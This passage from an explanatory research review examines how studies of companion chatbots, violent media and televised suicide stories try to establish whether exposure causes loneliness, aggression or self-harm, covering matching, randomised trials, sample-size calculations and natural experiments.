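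The researchers used *propensity score matching* to make the groups comparable. They used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar estimates. The estimates drew on how often people posted, which words they used, and how often their posts showed signs of depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Matching left 1,984 Replika users and about 5,600 to 6,800 people in each comparison group.

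They also compared how much each group changed over time, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If the share of posts with suicidal language rose from 2% to 4% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates for suicidal language ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the comparison group. Language about loneliness also increased relative to all three comparison groups.

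These results are more worrying than those of the panels, because they concern suicidal thoughts and the groups had similar earlier posts. The comparison with other chatbot users also makes a general interest in AI an unlikely explanation. But Yuan and colleagues measured language, using a program trained on posts from a suicide-support forum to identify suicidal posts. Someone writing about a friend's suicide might use many of the same words.

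The starting date is another problem, because a person's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they first used the app. Using that post as the starting date also means that only the later year could include posts in Replika forums, where people discuss loneliness and attachment. People may have written differently because they had joined a new forum, even if they felt no worse. Some may also have joined because the company had abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play, which distressed many users.

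Matching on a whole year of posts can also miss a recent crisis. A woman whose partner leaves her in June may download Replika in July, and her posts may grow darker over the following months whether or not she uses it. Her average for the previous year would look much like that of someone whose life was going well. Yuan and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before the starting date, but smoothed averages over a year could easily hide a few bad weeks.

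### What adjustment can repair

Statistical adjustment can solve some of these problems. It works well for differences that researchers measure accurately before the exposure begins. For the two claims about American teenagers, those differences include age, sex, earlier self-harm, depression, bullying, family conflict, and whether the teenager is in treatment or on a waiting list for it. Researchers would need to record all of these, along with suicidal thoughts, before emotional use begins, and then question the teenagers at least twice more.

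Adjusting for too much can distort a result as much as adjusting for too little. Suppose a chatbot leads a boy to see less of his friends, and his isolation then leads to self-harm. If researchers compare him only with equally isolated boys, their estimate will leave out part of the harm they are trying to measure. In a panel study, they can avoid this by adjusting for how often he saw his friends before he started using the chatbot, but not afterward.

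A *sensitivity analysis* can show how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. One common version is the *E-value*, which for a relative risk (RR) above 1 is RR + √(RR × (RR - 1)). A relative risk of 1.9 gives an E-value of 3.2, so a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was 3.2 times as common among users as among non-users and made self-harm 3.2 times as likely. A factor with a weaker link to chatbot use would need a stronger link to self-harm, and vice versa. In the invented population, vulnerability was about three times as common among heavy users and made self-harm ten times as likely, which was enough to explain the whole association.

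A history of suicidal thoughts could plausibly be that strong, so a relative risk of 1.9 from a survey without good data on that history would be weak evidence that chatbots cause self-harm. By contrast, smokers have at least ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The E-value for a relative risk of 10 is 19.5, and it is hard to think of a hidden factor linked that strongly to both smoking and cancer.

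Researchers can handle dropout the same way. They can assume that the heavy users who dropped out did somewhat worse than those who stayed in the study, then much worse, and report how much worse their outcomes would have to be to change the conclusion.

A *negative control* is a test of the study itself, in which researchers look for an association that the exposure could not plausibly have caused. If they find one, something else is distorting their results. In a well-known example from research on screens, researchers found that teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, then ran the same analysis on eating potatoes and wearing glasses. The association with potatoes was about as large as the one with technology, and the one with glasses was larger.

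The Japanese study may contain an accidental negative control. Among the uses studied, programming with ChatGPT was linked to declining well-being over time, and loneliness did not explain the link. Help with programming seems unlikely to make people miserable, even if programming itself is stressful. A demanding job could lead people both to program with ChatGPT and to feel worse, and similar pressures could affect the results for social use.

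For self-harm, the obvious negative control is the rate of self-harm before people started using a chatbot. If heavy users already had 1.9 times the risk of other people in the year before they first used one, the chatbot cannot have caused that difference. If the relative risk rose to 3 after they started, it would be much harder to attribute the increase to lasting differences between users and non-users. But a crisis that led people to start using the chatbot could also have caused the increase, so researchers would need to know why people started when they did.

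## Randomised experiments: what they have found and how large they must be

Researchers who assign people to a chatbot at random don't need to know why some of them would have chosen to use one. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, heavy users of a harmless chatbot had 1.9 times everyone else's risk of self-harm because a larger share of them were vulnerable. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, about 500 of the 1,000 vulnerable people end up in each group, so the risk is about 3.8% in both and the relative risk is about 1. Random assignment also tends to balance bullying, family conflict and anything else that nobody thought to ask about.

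This works only if the groups are large. With 10,000 people, 1,000 of them vulnerable, each group will usually have between 470 and 530 vulnerable people. With 20 people, two of them vulnerable, both would end up in the same group 47% of the time. Researchers also have to compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if some ignored their instructions. If they leave out everyone who gave up the chatbot after a bad week, the groups are again partly self-selected.

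### Television diets and two months of a violent game

Most experiments on violent media took less than an hour and ended with a measure such as the noise task, but a few lasted for weeks. *Television and Aggression* (1971), by the psychologists Seymour Feshbach and Robert Singer, reported on about 400 boys at seven residential schools and boys' homes. For six weeks, some of the boys could watch only violent programmes and the others only peaceful ones, while staff rated their aggression. In the boys' homes, those limited to peaceful programmes were more aggressive. Feshbach and Singer suggested that violent programmes had let the other boys work off their aggression in fantasy.

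A simpler explanation is that the boys on the peaceful diet resented losing their favourite programmes. Some protested so strongly about missing *Batman* that the researchers let them watch it. The staff who rated the boys could also see what each one was watching, which may have influenced the ratings. A trial that took a favourite chatbot away from teenagers could have both problems.

Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, avoided the first problem by giving people a game instead of taking one away. Adults who rarely played video games spent two months playing *Grand Theft Auto V*, a violent crime game, or *The Sims 3*, in which players run the daily lives of characters. A third group played nothing. The researchers tested aggression, empathy, impulsivity, depression and anxiety, and found no significant differences between the groups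 straight afterwards or two months later.

*Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* notes that the comparison game, *The Sims 3*, allows some cartoonish violence, but the third group makes this a minor problem. The small sample is a bigger problem. Only 77 people completed the trial, about 25 in each group, and a simple comparison of groups that small will reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The panel studies of violent games found associations of about 0.1 at most, which corresponds to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting that takes nearly 400 people per group. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* defends the view that games cause aggression by pointing out that some studies will miss the effect if it is typically small. That is correct, but it also means that small trials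 can never disprove that view.

### Films about suicide

A 2012 experiment in Vienna came closer to the question about chatbots. Researchers randomly assigned 95 adults to watch one of three Hollywood films about a person in a suicidal crisis. The main character of *'Night, Mother* dies by suicide; the main character of *A Single Man* recovers but then dies of a heart attack; and the main character of *Elizabethtown* recovers and falls in love. Before and after the film, participants answered a questionnaire about their reasons for living, which the researchers used to score their suicidal tendencies.

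The three films did not differ significantly in their effect on the average score. The researchers then split the participants at the middle of the scores recorded before the films. Among viewers of *'Night, Mother*, the average rose from 97 to 104 in the higher-scoring group and barely changed, from 57 to 56, in the lower-scoring group. This is the pattern one would expect if the film affected a susceptible subgroup, and the researchers were right to measure susceptibility before the exposure.

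But the group averages imply that only 11 of the people who watched *'Night, Mother* had higher scores. The researchers also made 36 before-and-after comparisons, covering six outcomes, three films and two halves of the sample. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance. Scores also rose by 4 points among the more suicidal viewers of *A Single Man*, though not significantly, so it is unclear whether the suicide at the end of *'Night, Mother* caused the rise among its viewers.

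For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded anyone whose suicidality or depression score was above a cut-off, and offered counselling to everyone else. The "more suicidal" half was therefore only moderately suicidal. The experiment is a reason to test for a susceptible subgroup in chatbot trials, but weak evidence that one exists.

### Trials of chatbots

In one of the largest chatbot trials, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The differences between the groups' results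 were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people with the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned to personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own.

Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one makes people better or worse off than not using one. More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people used it, so this part of the study is a panel study, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

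Fang and colleagues also adjusted their comparisons for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If the expressive voice harmed people by keeping them talking, this adjustment would hide part of the harm. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, excluding those who missed three days in a row, wrote too little or used the wrong mode. Anyone who stopped because the conversations upset them would be missing from the results.

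Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the suspected cause more directly. They identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that makes it seek a relationship with the user, then made five versions of the same chatbot by adding or subtracting that pattern at different strengths. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with claims of feelings and personal experiences at the warm end. Each of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, was assigned to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and half debated government policy.

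The warmer versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, people assigned to them were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people assigned to a warmer version rather than a colder one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But the estimated effect of warmth on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05), so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks.

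People who talked about their emotions had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial in which 1,506 people used the chatbot only once. Compared with that group, people who debated policy for a month had improved, and people who discussed their emotions had not changed. This suggests that emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than directly causing harm. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

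Neither of these trials assigned anyone to go without a chatbot for the month, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without one. It assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players said they had continued playing, and 22% of the Replika users said they had continued chatting.

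Guingrich and Graziano also looked for a susceptible subgroup. They classified 31 of the Replika users as vulnerable, based on loneliness, mental health conditions, low self-esteem and similar measures, and found that these users reported no greater social impact than the other 47. This offers limited reassurance because the measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so a vulnerable user harmed by Replika could get the same score as a resilient user helped by it. With groups of 31 and 47, the test could also reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

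Guingrich and Graziano describe another trial, by Chandra and colleagues, in which 149 people either had personal conversations with a chatbot every day for five weeks or used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

A chatbot can also be compared with another person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Students who use a chatbot instead of talking to each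 other may therefore miss out on a benefit, even if the chatbot does them no direct harm.

None of the four main trials reports self-harm as an outcome.

| Trial | Participants | Duration | Outcomes | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 enrolled, 981 analysed | 28 days | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, compulsive use | Minors, people not fluent in English, and participants who did not follow instructions |
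| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 enrolled, 1,820 reached the end | 4 weeks | Attachment, mood, emotional and social health | Minors, and people who failed attention or engagement checks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 enrolled, 155 analysed | 21 days | Loneliness, social health, desire for company | Minors, and online workers with approval ratings below 95% |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Everyone except first-semester students |

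The first three trials do not list poor mental health as a reason for exclusion, which is an advantage over the Vienna experiment. But a person in crisis is unlikely to sign up for a month of daily tasks and complete them on time. The doses were also small. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

People may also respond differently to a chatbot they have chosen. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) reports this as its main finding, from a 28-day trial with the same nine-group design. If it is right, a trial that assigns chatbots to people with little interest in them could underestimate both the comfort and the harm that chatbots bring to people who seek them out. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting people who are about to start using a companion chatbot and asking a random half to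 wait.

### How many people a trial of self-harm needs

Researchers could learn almost nothing about suicide attempts from four-week trials of this size, even if they asked about them. Roughly 9% of American high school students report an attempt in the past year. If the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had attempted suicide at that rate, which is much too high for adults, they would have made about seven attempts in four weeks, spread over nine groups.

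Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the exposure and p₂ the risk with it. The 7.85 comes from the 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of students who attempt suicide in a year from 9% to 11%. The expression in square brackets is 0.0819 + 0.0979 = 0.1798, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The trial therefore needs 7.85 × 0.1798 / 0.0004, or about 3,500, students in each group, followed for a year.

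A trial that measured suicide deaths would have to be far larger. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. To detect a doubling of that rate, a year-long trial would need about 168,000 people in each group, with about 24 suicides in one group and 47 in the other. Teenagers have a lower suicide rate than adults, so a trial restricted to them would have to be larger still.

| Outcome over one year | Risk without exposure | Risk with exposure | People needed per group |
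|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, risk doubles | 14 per 100,000 | 28 per 100,000 | 168,000 |
| Suicide, risk rises by a quarter | 14 per 100,000 | 17.5 per 100,000 | 2 million |
| Suicide attempt, high school students | 9% | 11% | 3,500 |
| Suicide attempt, risk rises by a tenth | 9% | 9.9% | 16,600 |
| Suicide attempt, teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts | 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| Suicide attempt, all teenagers | 1.90% | 1.91% | 29 million |

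The last two rows use the invented figures from the earlier example of a chatbot that harms only teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts. A trial of fewer than 30,000 teenagers could detect the harm to that subgroup. A trial would need more than twice as many 13-to-17-year-olds as live in the United States to detect the effect on the average teenager.

These figures assume that everyone follows instructions and nobody drops out. If a quarter of the students assigned to a chatbot stopped using it and a quarter of the comparison group started, the groups' risks would be 10.5% and 9.5% instead of 11% and 9%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of students needed, from 3,500 to about 14,100 per group. If only 39% finished, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, researchers would have to enrol about 9,100 students per group to end up with 3,500.

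The most effective way to make a trial smaller is to recruit people at higher risk. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* gives an average suicide rate of 862 per 100,000 a year in large pooled analyses of trials with depressed patients. At that rate, a trial would need about 2,700 people per group to detect a doubling of deaths. But the rate is inflated because researchers scaled it up from trials lasting only weeks or months, so a real trial would probably need more people. It would also have to include the people researchers are most reluctant to enrol.

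### The pooled antidepressant trials

When no single trial is large enough, researchers can combine many. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this in 2004, after an analysis of the antidepressant paroxetine found more suicidal behaviour among patients taking it. Depressed children are at risk of suicide with or without a drug, but the trials had assigned the drug or a placebo at random, so this existing risk could not explain a difference between the groups.

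The FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. *The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)* reports that about 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, and that none died by suicide. The average trial had about 183 patients, the same number that Guingrich and Graziano enrolled. A trial of that size would have, on average, about four cases in the drug group and two in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 patients per group, and the pooled trials had roughly twice that many.

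The original trials had not been designed to measure suicidality, and their doctors had described events inconsistently. Experts at Columbia University therefore reclassified the reports without knowing which patients had taken the drug. The Columbia scale later grew out of the same effort to define suicidal events consistently.

Later analyses mostly found smaller increases. One found rates of 3% with the drugs and 2% with a placebo among young people with depression, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another found rates of 4% with the drugs and 2.5% with a placebo. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites an estimate that one additional young person becomes suicidal for every 143 treated, while one benefits for every eight treated. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* lists several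 recent analyses that found no significant increase except with the drug venlafaxine. The evidence for some increase is fairly good, but the FDA's estimate that the risk doubles may be too high.

The pooled result also combines suicidal thoughts with behaviour, so it cannot show whether the drugs led to more attempts. It may not apply to the patients at greatest risk either, because trials of antidepressants have typically excluded suicidal patients, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. The FDA nevertheless acted without waiting for evidence on deaths. In October 2004 it ordered a prominent warning on the packaging and recommended close monitoring, ideally every week for the first month, according to *Suicide in pediatrics*.

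Researchers could not pool the existing chatbot trials in the same way, because those trials did not measure self-harm. If researchers asked the Columbia scale's questions at the start and end of every new trial and published the answers by group, they could pool 20 or 30 modest trials to detect an effect that no single trial could. This would cost little and could begin before anyone funds a very large trial.

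### Randomising protections

Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide, but they can assign a safeguard if nobody yet knows whether it works. Half of a chatbot's users, chosen at random, would get the safeguard at once. The other half would keep using the ordinary product and get the safeguard later if it proved useful. If there was less self-harm in the protected half than in the other, the ordinary product must have been causing some of it or failing to prevent it.

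Companies could test several kinds of protection in this way:

- A daily time limit or a night-time curfew would test whether heavy use is harmful.
- A less affectionate version of the model would test whether emotional attachment is harmful. The five versions used by Kirk and colleagues show that researchers can vary this trait in small steps.
- A version that starts afresh after a certain number of messages would test whether long conversations are harmful, as OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 suggested they might be.

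Only the companies have enough users for such a trial to measure deaths. If people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide die by suicide at 20 times the world average, as in the earlier example, their rate is 178 per 100,000 a year. A trial would need about 26,000 people per group to detect a protection that halved that rate. By the earlier estimate, 1.8 million people have such conversations with ChatGPT every week. OpenAI would still need a way to find out who had died, because it could not reliably tell from chat records alone.

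A company should not run or judge such a trial alone, because it would profit from a reassuring result. Medical trials commonly use an independent monitoring board, a few clinicians and statisticians who see each group's results during the trial and can stop it if one group is clearly doing worse. In a chatbot trial, the board's members should have no financial ties to the company, and the rules for stopping should be public before anyone enrols. Both groups should also have the same access to crisis support.

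Consent is harder to arrange, because a trial that measures suicide attempts should ask each user, even though companies routinely test product changes without asking. Trials with minors normally need a parent's consent too. Many teenagers who confide in a chatbot have told nobody else, so this requirement could exclude the most isolated ones. Some ethics committees might let some older teenagers consent for themselves if a clinician is available.

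The results could also be hard to interpret. A time limit might show no benefit because chatbots are harmless, because the limit was too generous or because users switched to another app. A sudden limit could also make some users worse, even if they would have been better off never starting. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about the end of the week's conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Researchers could introduce limits gradually and follow people long enough to distinguish a bad first week from a lasting effect.

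### Effects on friends and the Bradford trial

A trial that randomises individuals can miss effects that spread from one person to another. For example, a student randomly given a companion chatbot might stop texting a friend in her class who is in the comparison group. If both became lonelier by the same amount, the trial would show no difference between them, even though the chatbot had harmed both.

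Trials of restrictions have the opposite problem. If one girl loses access to social media while her friends keep it, she may miss their conversations and feel worse, whereas a whole class without access might talk in person instead. A trial that restricted only scattered individuals could therefore make restriction look harmful, even if restricting a whole class would help.

*A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* tested whether 82 British teenagers would accept 21 days without smartphones and social media. A much larger trial in Bradford, in northern England, assigns whole school year groups, so that friends in the same year are treated alike. The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), sets a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 to 36 year groups. In half of the year groups, an app will limit social media to an hour a day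 and block it from 9 pm to 7 am for six weeks. In the others, the same app will only record use. The main outcome is anxiety, measured by questionnaire before and after. The researchers also plan to examine pupils who were already anxious at the start, according to Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial*.

Pupils in a restricted year group will share the restriction with most of their closest friends at school, which makes the test much more like a rule for all teenagers. Some effects will still spread between groups, because each school will have both restricted and unrestricted year groups, and pupils have siblings and friends in other years. The trial's register entry lists missing out on social events, and being bullied as a result, among the risks. Assigning whole schools instead would reduce the spread, but with only 10 to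 12 schools taking part, a chance difference between them could easily distort the result.

Assigning groups rather than individuals also requires more people, because pupils in the same year group resemble each other and so each provides less independent information. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. With 125 pupils in a year group and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.24. A trial to detect a rise in suicide attempts from 9% to 11% would then need about 7,900 pupils on each side instead of 3,500, or more than 120 year groups in total. The Bradford trial is too small to detect such a rise, and self-harm is not among its listed outcomes.

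The UK school trial has no results yet. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* reports that enrolment began in September 2026 and can continue until March 2027, and that the researchers hope to finish their analyses by the middle of summer 2027. The trial will not test chatbots directly, because the restricted apps include TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram but no dedicated chatbot apps. A pupil who has used up her hour on the restricted apps could open ChatGPT instead. A chatbot trial in schools could use the same design with a different list of apps, but it would have to record use of every major chatbot to see whether pupils had switched to an unrestricted one.

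## Natural experiments: broadcasts, new technology and product changes

In a *natural experiment*, an event changes what people are exposed to without anyone running a trial. If a data centre fault shuts down a companion chatbot for a weekend, lonely and contented users lose it at the same time, so self-selection cannot explain why that weekend differs from the one before. Such an event can affect millions of people, including suicidal teenagers whom no ethics committee would allow into a trial of a chatbot suspected of causing harm.

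The event has to meet three conditions:

1. It changes people's exposure. A ban that most teenagers evade by typing in a false birthday changes very little.
2. Its timing, and the choice of people it affects, have nothing to do with their risk. A company that withdraws a feature because more of its users are harming themselves breaks this condition.
3. It affects the outcome only through the exposure. If a ban comes with weeks of news about a teenager's suicide, the news might affect other teenagers too.

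Self-harm rates change with the seasons and over the years, so comparing them before and after the event is not enough. Researchers therefore use the change among similar people whom the event did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it. Yuan and colleagues applied this method, called *difference-in-differences*, to Reddit posts. In the invented example below, one state bars minors from companion chatbots and its neighbour does not. The figures are emergency visits for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers.

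| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the ban | 400 | 420 | +20 |
| State without it | 300 | 345 | +45 |
| Difference in the changes | | | -25 |

The state with the ban had more visits than its neighbor, and its visits rose from 400 to 420 per 100,000 teenagers after the ban. If they had risen by 45, as they did next door, they would have reached 445, so the ban prevented an estimated 25 visits per 100,000. The two states can start at different levels, but the method assumes that visits would have changed by the same amount in both without the ban. This assumption is called *parallel trends*. Researchers can partly check it by seeing whether visits in the two states changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

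The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of visits or the same percentage. Visits in the second state rose by 15%. A 15% rise in the first state would have meant 460 visits, so the estimate would be that the ban prevented 40 visits rather than 25. Researchers should choose between the two calculations before they see the data.

### The arrival of television

In 1973 a small town in British Columbia, which researchers called "Notel", still had no television because the signal did not reach it. *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978) describes how they compared it with two other small towns. "Unitel" received one Canadian channel, and "Multitel" received that channel and three American networks. The researchers visited all three towns in 1973 and again in 1975, two years after Notel got the Canadian channel.

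Tannis Williams, who led the project, published the results in *The Impact of Television* (1986). Observers counted acts of physical aggression among 45 young schoolchildren in the three towns. Over the two years the rate rose by 160% in Notel and did not change significantly in the other towns. Notel had lacked television because of poor reception, not because parents disapproved of it, so self-selection is an unlikely explanation. But Notel was a single town, with about 15 of the 45 children. A new bully at the school or a change of teacher could have raised the rate only there, and difference-in-differences cannot separate the effect of such a local event from the effect of television.

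The United States provided a larger test because regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some places got television years before others. *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (Hennigan, Heath and colleagues, 1984) compared places where television arrived in 1951 with places where it arrived in 1955. The late places served as the comparison group for the 1951 arrival, and the early places did so for the 1955 arrival. For coincidence to explain the same result in both comparisons, it would have had to happen twice, four years apart.

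Theft rose consistently when television arrived, in both periods and in both state and city data, but violent crime, burglary and car theft did not. This fits poorly with the theory that viewers imitate what they see, because crime shows of the time portrayed violence much more often than theft. In an earlier paper with the same title, Calder (1982) tentatively suggested that advertisements and programmes about well-off people had made poorer viewers feel deprived. Such content may therefore have caused crime, though hardly anyone was worried about it.

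Hennigan and colleagues warned against reading too much into the result for violence, because the crimes that did not increase were all more serious than the one that did. Television might have led to more fights in playgrounds without affecting the murder rate. Similarly, chatbots could increase self-injury without increasing deaths.

A later comparison of cities that got television early and late suggests the opposite. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, in a chapter on the Freakonomics website, report that the two groups had similar rates of violent crime before television, but that by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early cities. Perhaps the effect took a generation to appear, as children who had grown up with television reached adulthood. But crime rates in two groups of cities can also diverge over 20 years for many other reasons, so the parallel-trends assumption becomes harder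 to believe as the period gets longer.

### Violent films and time off the streets

The amount of violence in the most popular films in American cinemas varies from one weekend to the next, mostly because of studios' release schedules. The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna used this variation as a natural experiment in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009). They compared the audiences for violent films between 1995 and 2004 with assaults on the same days.

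Dahl and DellaVigna found that assaults fell when more people watched violent films. For each additional million viewers, violent crime was 1.1 to 1.3% lower between 6 pm and midnight, and lower still in the early morning. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

They did not conclude that violent scenes calm people down. Violent films attract young men, who commit many of the assaults, and a man in a cinema isn't drinking or fighting outside a bar. He also tends to be more sober when he leaves. Suppose that 1,000 such men would commit five assaults on a night out, one if they watched a comedy and two if they watched a violent film. The violent film would double assaults compared with the comedy, but on nights when it drew the men away from bars, the police would record a fall from five to two.

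Laboratory experiments compare watching a violent film with watching a comedy, while Dahl and DellaVigna mostly compared it with a night out. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the laboratory findings, but it is more useful for policing. Chatbot studies face the same difficulty. A boy who talks to a chatbot until 2 am is neither drinking with his friends nor confiding in them. Researchers studying a sudden ban would measure the combined effect of losing the conversations and of whatever he does instead, so they could not tell whether the chatbot's replies were harmful.

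### Suicides on television

In 1982 the sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides and fatal single-vehicle crashes in the United States rose after suicide stories in soap operas in 1977. He had taken the dates from newspaper summaries, and Kessler and Stipp (1984) found that he had misdated eight of the 13 stories. If a character dies on Tuesday and a researcher dates the story to Saturday, he will count deaths on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday as occurring before the broadcast. Kessler and Stipp corrected the dates, added several stories Phillips had missed, used daily figures and found no link between the stories and the deaths. Ronald Kessler had also worked on the panel study run by NBC, and a network would welcome this result, but other researchers can check the broadcast dates for themselves.

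News reports seemed to provide better evidence. Phillips and Carstensen (1986), in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide*, examined 38 stories broadcast between 1973 and 1979. Counting the week after each story, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, compared with an expected 1,555. The increase was larger when more networks carried the story. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988) extended the data to 1984 and found that teenage suicides fell after such stories from 1981 onwards. Over the whole period, there was no significant association between the stories and teenage suicides.

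Studies of television films disagreed as well. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (Gould and Shaffer, 1986) counted suicide attempts by teenagers in the New York area around the broadcasts of four films, and found an average of 22 in the two weeks after a film and 14 in the two weeks before. Deaths by suicide also exceeded the predicted number after three of the films. *Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* (Berman, 1988) used national figures for deaths and found no increase after three films. Berman suggested that imitation may depend on the film, the viewer, the time and the place. Chance could also explain part of the disagreement, because few teenagers in one urban area die by suicide in any two weeks.

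The most persuasive study of a fictional suicide is *The Werther effect after television films* (Schmidtke and Häfner, 1988). It examined a six-part serial about the suicide of a 19-year-old male student, which West German television showed in 1981 and again in 1982. The repeat made it possible to compare five periods: before, during and after the first showing, then during and after the second. Suicides by the means shown in the serial rose most among males aged 15 to 19, by up to 175% over periods of up to 70 days. The increase was smaller in older groups, and there was none among men over 40 or women over 30. In some male groups, the increase after each showing also corresponded to the size of its audience.

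Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for an increase that happened twice, mainly among people who resembled the main character, and involved the means he used. But some of these people might otherwise have died by suicide using other means, so the increase in total suicides could be smaller. Large percentage increases can also come from small numbers of deaths. A rise from 4 deaths to 11, for example, is also a rise of 175%.

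### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, on 31 March 2017. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly deaths in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Before the release, an average of 116 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month. In April 2017, 190 did, according to Courthouse News.

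That is 63% above the average, but suicides in this age group had been increasing for years and are more common in spring. After allowing for both, Bridge and colleagues estimated that the rate rose by 29% in April. Using a separate forecasting method, they estimated that 195 more young people died by suicide between April and December than expected. They found no significant rise among adults. They also found no change in homicides, which they used as a negative control because the series should not have affected them.

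The range given for the 195 extra deaths, 168 to 222, is much too narrow. It is the range you get if you treat only the extra deaths as subject to chance (195 ± 1.96 × √195). But the 195 is the difference between an actual total of about 1,346 deaths and a forecast. Chance alone could move that total by about 72 in either direction, so even with a perfect forecast, the range should be at least 123 to 267.

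The results also contradicted a prediction by Bridge and colleagues, who had expected the series to affect girls most because its main character is a girl. Instead, the April rate rose by 35% among boys, and the 15% rise among girls was not statistically significant. The German serial, by contrast, had most affected the people who were most like its main character.

Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, raised two further objections in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He pointed out that suicide among males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017, which is too much to blame on one television series. If a rate is accelerating, a forecast that assumes steady growth will be too low, and every later month will seem to have extra deaths. Romer removed a curved trend from the boys' figures and still found a rise in April. But he found an equally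 large rise in March, before anyone could have watched more than a day of the series, and no sustained rise afterwards.

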